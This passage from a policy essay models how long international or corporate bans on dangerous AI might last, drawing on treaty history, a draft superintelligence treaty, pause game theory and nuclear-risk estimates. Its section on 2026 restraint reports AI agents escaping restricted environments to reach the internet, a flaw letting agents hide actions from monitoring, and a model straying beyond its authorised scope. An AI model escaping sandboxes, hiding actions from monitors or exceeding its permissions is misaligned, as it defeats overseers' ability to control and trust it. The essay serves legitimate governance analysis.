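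Each lapse in the ban has a one-in-three chance of ending in a deployment, so a deployment takes three lapses on average. Each lapse follows about 33 years under the ban and lasts about 7 years on average, so the average wait is 120 years, compared with 20 years with no ban.

| Situation | Deployment within 50 years | Within 100 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 92% | 99% | 20 years |
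| Ban lapses at 3% a year, returns at 10% | 32% | 56% | 120 years |
| The same, but it never returns | 57% | 89% | 53 years |
| The same, but it lapses at 1% | 13% | 26% | 320 years |
| The same, but it returns at 50% | 12% | 23% | 387 years |
| The same, but the hazard during a lapse is 20% | 59% | 85% | 55 years |

Restoring a ban quickly helps about as much as making it hard to break. A ban that governments usually restore within two years does slightly better than one that lasts three times as long but takes ten years to restore. This is a reason to keep inspectors and records in place even while a ban has lapsed. None of these changes makes the total hazard finite, though. That would require lapses to become rarer and rarer over time, or something else to end the danger.

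### How long do agreements last?

If a ban has a 3% chance of lapsing each year, it lasts 33 years on average. Two arms-control treaties give that figure some support. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 both bound the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, for an unlimited period. The United States left the first in 2002 and the second in 2019, so each lasted about thirty years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses the INF Treaty. The United States cited Russian violations when it withdrew, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty either.

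Treaties with an end date have not lasted as long. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, came into force in 2011 and expired in February 2026. After its predecessor, START I, expired in December 2009, the two countries took 14 months to restore limits. They have never replaced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A restoration rate of 10% a year falls between these cases, but a handful of treaties can't establish how often limits lapse or how quickly they are restored.

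Treaties with many members seem to last longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and nearly every country belongs to it. However, North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but Scher and colleagues note that these did not stop the weapons programme. The treaty survived North Korea's withdrawal, but a ban on dangerous AI might fail after one such defection, because a single developer is enough to deploy misaligned AI. By that standard, the Non-Proliferation Treaty lasted 33 years.

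An agreement can also end because governments replace it with a stronger one. Scher and colleagues give the example of GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, which governments replaced in 1994 with the treaty that created the World Trade Organization.

Some philosophers hope that public anger would sustain a ban, particularly if AI put many people out of work. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good example of labour unrest permanently ending automation in a field. Unrest has tended to delay machines, and the Luddites failed to keep them out of the English textile industry. New Jersey is a partial exception, because a law inspired by worries about automation still bars drivers there from pumping their own petrol.

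Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that such a ban would spread. Unrest in Europe does little to change policy in China or the United States, and countries without a ban would probably grow faster, which would give countries with one a reason to abandon it. AI also becomes harder to remove as an economy relies on it more. A ban that came late, after AI had caused widespread unemployment, might have more supporters but be harder to keep.

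### Restraint in 2026

The companies' own pauses have been far shorter than any treaty. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. It resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

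OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

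The pause lasted eleven days, or 3% of a year, so even if the hazard had fallen to zero during it, the company would have removed only 3% of its risk for that year. The repairs matter more because they could lower the hazard afterwards, provided they work and future systems don't find new ways out. In April, Anthropic similarly froze changes to its training exercises for a month. Both companies stopped for long enough to fix a problem they had already found, and a company under competitive pressure may not be able to stop for longer.

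Holding back a finished system is closer to the restraint the deployment argument describes. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such a decision isn't final, because the company still has the system and can reconsider whenever its test results improve or a rival releases something comparable.

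In 2023 Anthropic pledged to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, after about two and a half years, which was still longer than any of the pauses lasted. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest. In the two-state model, if a ban lasted two and a half years on average and, once lapsed, returned at a rate of 10% a year, the chance of deployment within 50 years would be 85%, not much below the 92% with no ban.

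OpenAI and Anthropic are also among the six signatories of the White House Accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

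Officials and the companies began setting deadlines for the Accord when they met on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. They agreed only to "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

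The Accord's commitments don't require any company to hold a system back, so it isn't a ban that could later lapse. If its audits are good, it may lower the hazard in years without a ban. A government that wanted to go further could build on the audits, but Condon reported that Trump told reporters the US is not going to be "putting on brakes".

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose a different kind of agreement from the Accord, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They argue that all countries need to take part because a partial halt would gain little time. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably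 catch up in a couple of years.

The draft treaty limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Allowed without oversight |

The prohibition's threshold is slightly below the computation used to train some leading open models of 2025. By the middle of that year, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. The coalition couldn't recall the ones whose weights were public, but the lower cap on further training would at least prevent people from improving them much.

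To make the limits enforceable, the draft would also require anyone with computing power equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s could complete a training run of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24. Small groups could therefore train small models without asking permission, but would struggle to train a prohibited one in secret.

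Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about four years a run of 10^22 operations would achieve what takes 10^24 today, so anyone could reach the prohibited level without oversight. Sudden breakthroughs could weaken the limits faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years of ordinary progress, and another advance of that size could come with little warning.

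The draft responds by banning research that would make general AI much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that avoid monitored facilities. Inspectors would also check the code of every monitored run against a list of approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had broken the research ban. A technical body would test the resulting models to see whether models trained with the same amount of computation were still becoming more capable, and could lower the limits if they were.

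How long the halt could work depends mostly on the research ban. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of its recent rate, a halt that would otherwise work for four years could work for about 42. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to track many of the people who matter. They estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. They are less confident about detecting a few researchers developing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers. A data centre with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, but finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, and lower limits would require inspectors to look for them.

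The process for changing the limits also has a political weakness. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten them immediately, but only for thirty days. After that, the tighter limits would need approval from an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, either of which could refuse. If the two disagreed about how dangerous a new algorithm was, the looser limits would return by default. Better algorithms could then make the limits useless while the treaty remained in force.

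Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with no end date, but any country could leave with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, other members could still sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb facilities that it used to pursue superintelligence. These rules mainly affect what happens after a lapse. A country that had given up its chips would need years to become dangerous again, which would leave time to restore the ban. But a government determined to leave might refuse to hand anything over. Scher and colleagues also suggest stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

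The researchers acknowledge that no government currently has the political will for such a treaty. They also accept that a country outside the treaty or a secret project within it might make it fail, and that leaders might eventually abandon it if they feared a secret project would succeed.

### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

In Gan's model, a pause agreed between rivals reaches its limit much earlier. *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026, describes two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. The visible gap between them stays the same, but a country that secretly resumed would have more computing power than when the pause began. It would catch up sooner, leaving the other side less time to notice and respond.

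Gan starts with a follower six months behind the leader. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader's advances. This gets harder as the gap closes, so the follower needs twelve months to catch a leader that has paused. If computing power doubles every six months, a follower that starts cheating one year into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months.

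Whether cheating pays depends on the chance of being caught in time. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it pulls ahead without an answer. A country that is caught in time ends up in a race. If inspectors would discover a violation at a rate of m per month, and the cheater needs w months, it escapes detection with probability e^(−mw). Compliance is at least as good as cheating if

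3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which requires an escape probability of 68% or less. Inspectors therefore need only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough to deter a government that makes this calculation, but one that misjudged its chances and cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

As the time a cheater would need to catch up (w) shrinks, the required discovery rate (m) rises, and so does the cost of inspections. The required rate is about 0.032 discoveries a month at the start of the pause and 0.067 after two years. Each of the two countries gains 1.5 from cooperating, and under Gan's assumed costs that gain covers a rate of at most 0.056. The required rate reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when a cheater would need 6.9 months to catch up. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

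| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| Responding to a violation takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worth starting |

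Near-equal rivals have the most trouble reaching an agreement because neither has much time to respond to the other. Cheaper monitoring might still make one possible. If monitoring cost half as much, there would be enough time for a pause to begin even if the follower had as much computing power as the leader.

Gan compares these figures with the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. In his example, a five-year pause would not be sustainable without changes such as cheaper monitoring. He cautions that the dates depend on the payoffs and costs he chose and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Nobody knows how much governments would give up to avoid a race, and the prospect of renewing an agreement might make them more willing to comply.

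A very dangerous race gives countries more reason to want a pause, but it can also make the pause harder to enforce. Gan's simulations give an 80% chance of catastrophe if the two countries race. He finds that at this level of risk, a country that caught a cheater at the start would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart wouldn't be credible and inspections couldn't deter anyone. After about six months of safety research, racing would be survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement would then last only until month 10.4.

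A pause may not help much even if everyone complies. In the simulations, a two-year joint pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to get through takeoff ends the danger for both, perhaps by using its AI defensively. If each country has to get through takeoff separately, the same pause reduces the chance only from 99% to 79%.

In Gan's analysis, time runs out because computing power grows, whereas Scher and colleagues worry mostly about algorithms. Their draft would slow both. It bans work on better chips and requires monitoring of new ones, but lets factories make more chips of existing designs. They considered stopping production or destroying existing chips, but monitoring looked feasible, so they judged that the extra warning time didn't clearly justify either step. Gan's results strengthen the case for stopping production, at least between countries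 that don't trust each other's inspections.

### A halt until researchers solve alignment

Keeping a ban in force for centuries would take an authority strong enough to override governments that changed their minds, which brings back the dangers of Bostrom's surveillance state. The draft treaty would require less surveillance, since it would monitor chips and researchers instead of everybody, but Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse its controls. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave control of it to between one and ten people, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. The comparison is fair if the alternative is an unregulated race, but governments could also regulate AI companies more tightly without halting development.

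Supporters of a halt can also answer that it needn't be permanent. Scher and colleagues would lift theirs when it was safe to do so. The conditions might include a research field with a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a single internationally monitored project to build it. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Even if alignment proved easy, they think leaders would want years to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power.

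The table gives the chance that a misaligned deployment comes before a solution to alignment, as in the earlier race, but now with the ban that lapses at 3% a year and returns at 10%. It assumes the ban has no effect on how fast researchers find the solution.

| Alignment solved, chance per year | No ban | Ban that can lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 44% |
| 5% | 50% | 12% |
| 10% | 33% | 5% |

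An imperfect ban therefore helps a great deal if alignment is likely to be solved eventually. But its average life has to be much longer than the expected wait for a solution. If the chance of a solution is 5% a year, the wait is 20 years on average. To reduce the risk of deployment from 12% to 5%, the ban's lapse rate would have to fall to about 1.1% a year, which means an average life of 90 years. Some of the risk comes from the ban failing early, and some from alignment taking far longer than 20 years.

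A halt could also delay solving alignment, because researchers might need stronger models to study the problems those models have, or to do much of the research for them. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level AI could solve alignment quickly, or that its developers could trust its answers, and prefer to wait. If the halt cut the annual chance of solving alignment from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of a misaligned deployment would be 23%, compared with 50% without a halt. The halt would do more harm than good only if it cut the annual chance of solving alignment below about 0.8%, a slowdown of more than sixfold. That is conceivable if alignment depends on experiments that the halt forbids, so the case for a long halt depends partly on what researchers can learn from existing models.

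Someone would also have to decide that the conditions for ending the halt had been met. In the draft, major changes require agreement between the United States and China, and other countries can only make recommendations unless they join the executive council. If those two governments benefited from controlling the world's AI chips, they might be slow to agree that the danger had passed.

Advanced AI could prevent lapses by making institutions much more durable, since AI systems could monitor people constantly and carry out the same instructions for as long as somebody kept them running. Scher and colleagues fear that whoever first controls a superintelligence could gain this kind of permanent power. Using AI to enforce a ban could bring the lapse rate close to zero, but it would make the ban's mistakes very hard to undo. The governments would also need AI that they could trust with the task,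 and the halt exists because they don't have it.

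## What happened to earlier predictions of this form?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record for judging whether restraint lasts. From the 1950s onwards, scientists, philosophers and politicians argued that if enough states held enough bombs for enough years, somebody would use one. Some gave dates, which have passed without this happening.

### Forecasts with dates

In a 1960 speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, C. P. Snow made a simple version of the argument. Snow was a British novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official. He said that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness", and that the motives didn't matter. Unless governments agreed to stop nuclear tests, he expected China and several other states to have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and some of those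 bombs to go off within ten. He called those explosions a certainty, and said that an agreement carried only a finite risk.

Later accounts have made the forecast sound bolder than it was. According to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), Snow concluded that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". In the speech, he predicted explosions only if there was no test ban, and explosions need not mean a war.

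In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that without a test ban there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

A test ban came in August 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy told reporters that more than 90 governments had signed by 12 September. But the treaty allowed underground tests, France and China stayed out, and the superpowers went on enlarging their arsenals. Much of the arms race that Snow feared therefore went ahead, yet no nuclear explosion occurred outside a test. Accidents came closest to causing one. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and both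 times the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

Kennedy's numbers were much too high. By 1970 five states had tested nuclear weapons, and Israel had probably built some. India tested a device in 1974, which makes seven nuclear states at most by 1975, less than half of his lower figure for that year. There are nine today. South Africa also built a few bombs, then dismantled them. Snow may have been right that a dozen or more states could soon have built nuclear weapons, but most of them chose not to. Counts of AI developers near the frontier also measure ability, so they may overstate how many would deploy a misaligned AI.

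Predictions that needed only one more state to act were more accurate. Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, recalls the Franck Report, which seven nuclear scientists sent to the American government in June 1945. They warned that other nations might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb almost exactly four years after Hiroshima.

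The philosopher Bertrand Russell also made the argument without giving a date. According to the lecture *From Protest to Survival*, in 1957 he called nuclear war a statistical near-certainty. Thirty years later, the lecturer admitted that it hadn't happened but thought it probably would in the next thirty unless there was some dramatic resolution of the world's predicament. Those thirty years have also passed without a nuclear war, though the end of the Cold War soon after the lecture may count as such a resolution.

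Writers often credit Russell with a tightrope comparison, in which one can reasonably expect a man to walk safely for ten minutes but not for two hundred years. Two hundred years contains about 10.5 million ten-minute stretches, so he would have an even chance of staying up throughout if his chance of falling in each were about one in 15 million.

In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, Russell used another image, which fits a nuclear crisis better. He compared brinkmanship to the game of "Chicken!", in which two fast cars drive straight at each other until one swerves. Whether they crash depends on what each driver expects the other to do, and a driver who has had one bad fright may swerve earlier next time.

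### What do 81 quiet years imply?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the hazard rate has been constant at λ a year, the chance of 81 years without use is e^(−81λ), which is 5% when λ is about 3.7%. The record therefore rules out constant rates above about 3.7% a year at the 95% confidence level, but it doesn't rule out lower ones.

| Constant rate per year | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of use in the next 100 years |
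|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.3% | 78% | 26% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 86% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.03% | over 99.9% |

If the risk of nuclear use were 1% a year, 81 years without it would be unremarkable, and nuclear use in the next century would still be more likely than not. Snow's deadline, read as a 95% chance of an explosion within ten years, implies a rate of about 30% a year. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without an explosion would be less than one in ten billion. Snow and the others were wrong about how soon nuclear weapons would be used, but a century is too short to show whether they were wrong that nuclear use would happen eventually.

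The constant rate is a simplification. The record limits only the cumulative hazard since 1945, H, which was probably below 3. At 1% a year, H would be 0.81. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was right, those two weeks added 0.4 to 0.7 to H, the same as 40 to 70 years at 1%.

The estimate also depends on the starting belief. An observer in 1945 might have had an exponential prior with a mean of 5% a year, like the one used earlier for an unknown hazard. After 81 years without nuclear use, their estimate would have fallen to about 1% a year, and they would put the chance of nuclear use in the next century at 50%.

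### Hellman's estimates

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, has spent decades trying to quantify the risk of nuclear war. In his 1980s essay *Nuclear War*, he compared deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who plays once a day with a six-chambered revolver will soon be dead. With 600 chambers, the chance of dying in the first month is only about 5%, but the player still dies eventually. Hellman argued that every small war, false alarm and drunken officer pulls the trigger again, and that over a century nuclear war becomes "virtually inevitable". He thought that halving the 50,000 warheads that then existed wouldn't change that, because each of the remaining 25,000 could still cause an accident far worse than Chernobyl.

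Hellman's later figures are lower than that phrase suggests. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war at around 1% a year, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. Over a century this gives a 63% chance of war, with a range of 26% to 95%, so war is close to inevitable only at the top of the range.

He reaches the estimate by ruling out 10% and 0.1% a year. At 10%, the chance of surviving sixty years of mutual deterrence would have been less than one in 500. He considers 0.1% too low because it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war. The historical record supports the upper limit, but the lower one rests on judgment. Hellman has informally polled about a thousand people, and the vast majority agreed with both limits, but their agreement isn't evidence about the rate. The 81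 years without such a war favour 0.1% over 1% by odds of only about two to one.

### Why near misses matter

There is little evidence about the probability of a war that hasn't happened, but some of the steps that could lead to one have happened. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout Hellman wrote for his students, multiplies the chances of those steps. He counts three events in fifty years that could have set off a crisis over Cuba, a rate of 6% a year: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat of a new blockade, and the plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a crisis, so he estimates a crisis rate of 2% a year. He puts the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, which makes the chance of nuclear use from this one cause 0.2% to 1% a year.

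These factors are all uncertain. One crisis in fifty years is consistent with any constant rate between about 0.05% and 11% a year. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the chance of war in 1962 was about 1%, which would reduce Hellman's result to 0.02% a year.

Hellman discounts Bundy's figure because the American leaders were unaware of some of the dangers. American destroyers forced Soviet submarines to the surface without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. According to one crew member, one captain thought war might have started and ordered his torpedo armed before others calmed him down. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion of Cuba, where Soviet forces had battlefield nuclear weapons that nobody in Washington knew about. On the most dangerous day, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace,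 and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles that their pilots could have fired on their own.

None of these episodes ended in a nuclear explosion, so they are also evidence that people hold back under pressure. Suppose there had been ten near misses since 1945, each with an independent 10% chance of escalating. The chance that all ten ended safely would be 35%. At 1% each, it would be 90%. We therefore can't estimate the risk from the number of near misses without some idea of how likely each was to escalate. In *Reflections*, a chapter from a study of nuclear risk, Scouras compares case studies, expert judgment, risk analysis and complex systems theory, and finds that none is "a silver bullet".

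Near misses can also reduce later risk. The Strategist argues that comparing nuclear war to repeated coin flips is misleading, since war was less likely in 1963 precisely because it had been so likely in 1962. It also repeats the opponents' claim that a 1% chance over 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. Even if the periods were independent, the figure would be 87%, the same as for 200 decisions at 1% each.

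The Strategist closes with a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year and each year's risk is 80% of the previous year's, the total risk for all time is only 5%. The sum is correct, but the condition is hard to meet, because governments would have to reduce the annual risk to about one in 9,000 within twenty years and then keep reducing it.

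Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thinks the risk has risen. He writes that the world was playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and once a year during the war. With a six-chambered gun, that is a rise from about 1% a year to 17%. Even an estimate this high is hard to refute quickly, because at that rate the world would have had a 58% chance of getting through the war's first three years.

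### When does survival distort the record?

Some people object that 81 years without a nuclear war prove nothing about how likely one was, because if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years. People in worlds that survived may underestimate how dangerous those worlds were, just as pilots who return from a mission can tell you little about what brought down the others.

The strength of the objection depends on how much the event would have destroyed. A single bomb on a single city would have left billions of people to record it, so the absence of any nuclear use since 1945 is ordinary evidence. Even a full-scale war would probably have left survivors. The absence of such a war since 1945 would normally favour a rate of 0.3% a year over one of 3% by about nine to one. If a war would have halved the number of people alive today, and we treat ourselves as a random draw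 from everyone who might have been alive at each rate, the odds fall to about five to one. They would fall to two to one if a war left only a tenth as many people, and if it left none, the absence of war would favour neither rate.

Critics reject the objection even for extinction. A prisoner who survives because fifty expert marksmen all miss could never have observed his own death, but he still has an excellent reason to believe that they meant to miss, because that makes his survival far more likely. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival to 2026 is evidence that the annual risk of extinction is low. Defenders answer that the prisoner knew he existed before the shots were fired, whereas most people alive today learned at the same time that they existed and that humanity had survived. That reply is weakest for people old enough to remember 1945, who could have estimated the risk then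 and revised the estimate with each year they survived.

For AI, the problem would affect only records of catastrophes that leave no witnesses. People can still count the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 and the deployments of misaligned systems that do limited harm.

### Technologies that people have held back

Restraint over nuclear use has lasted, but in other fields it has varied widely.

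In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Many countries soon outlawed human reproductive cloning, and no birth of a cloned person has been confirmed in the 29 years since the announcement. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so human cloning is probably biologically possible. But cloning often fails (Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts), and it offers most parents little that ordinary fertility treatment doesn't. If the chance of a cloned birth were the same every year, 29 years without one would rule out only chances above about 10% a year, and somebody might have kept a birth secret.

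Restraint over heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit, failed much sooner. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third edited child was born later. His team was small, used a widely available technique and kept the pregnancies quiet. A court jailed him for three years, and no other scientist is confirmed to have done the same since. He Jiankui seems to have believed that he was doing good, as one would expect from the unilateralist's curse.

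The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no system of inspections. Most members obeyed it, but the Soviet Union signed it and almost at once began secretly expanding its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and outsiders couldn't be sure of the truth until Russia admitted it in 1992. Even so, there has been no confirmed large-scale use of biological weapons on a battlefield since 1972.

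| Case | Who could do it | Can others see a violation? | Incentive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Skilled laboratories with a fertility clinic | Only once there is a child to test | Weak | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable genome editing | Small teams with a fertility clinic | Only if somebody reveals it | Moderate: fame and possible health benefits | Broken in 2018, none confirmed since |
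| Biological weapons after 1972 | Many states | Rarely | Strong for military rivals | Broken in secret within a few years |
| Building nuclear weapons | States with advanced industry | Usually, from tests and large plants | Strong, but weaker for states with a nuclear ally | Nine states, not 15 or more |
| Using nuclear weapons | Nine states | At once | Weak, because of retaliation | None since 1945 |

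Restraint lasted best where few actors were capable, others could see violations, and the incentive to break it was weak. No single feature was sufficient. Few states could have matched the Soviet biological programme, but it stayed secret despite its size. Many laboratories could attempt human cloning, yet the lack of demand seems to have protected the ban. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of three features, and a ban that appears to have held may have failed in secret.

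For now, AI shares some of the favourable features. Few companies can train the strongest models, and the data centres they need are hard to hide. That makes a ban on very large training runs easier to monitor than a ban on biological weapons. Both advantages will gradually weaken as training gets cheaper.

AI developers have much weaker incentives for restraint than leaders deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. A leader who launches a nuclear weapon can expect retaliation within the hour, but a company that deploys a more capable model can expect revenue and a lead over its rivals. Deploying AI is therefore more like building nuclear weapons than using them, and restraint over building them didn't last. The United States built them as soon as it could, and the Soviet Union followed four years later.

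Violations may also go unnoticed. Anyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but a misaligned system may look exactly like an aligned one, even to its developer. The harm from He Jiankui's experiment was also limited: it affected three children, and governments could punish him and restore the norm. Nearly everyone kept the rule he broke, but that level of compliance would not be sufficient if one deployment of misaligned AI were enough to cause a catastrophe.
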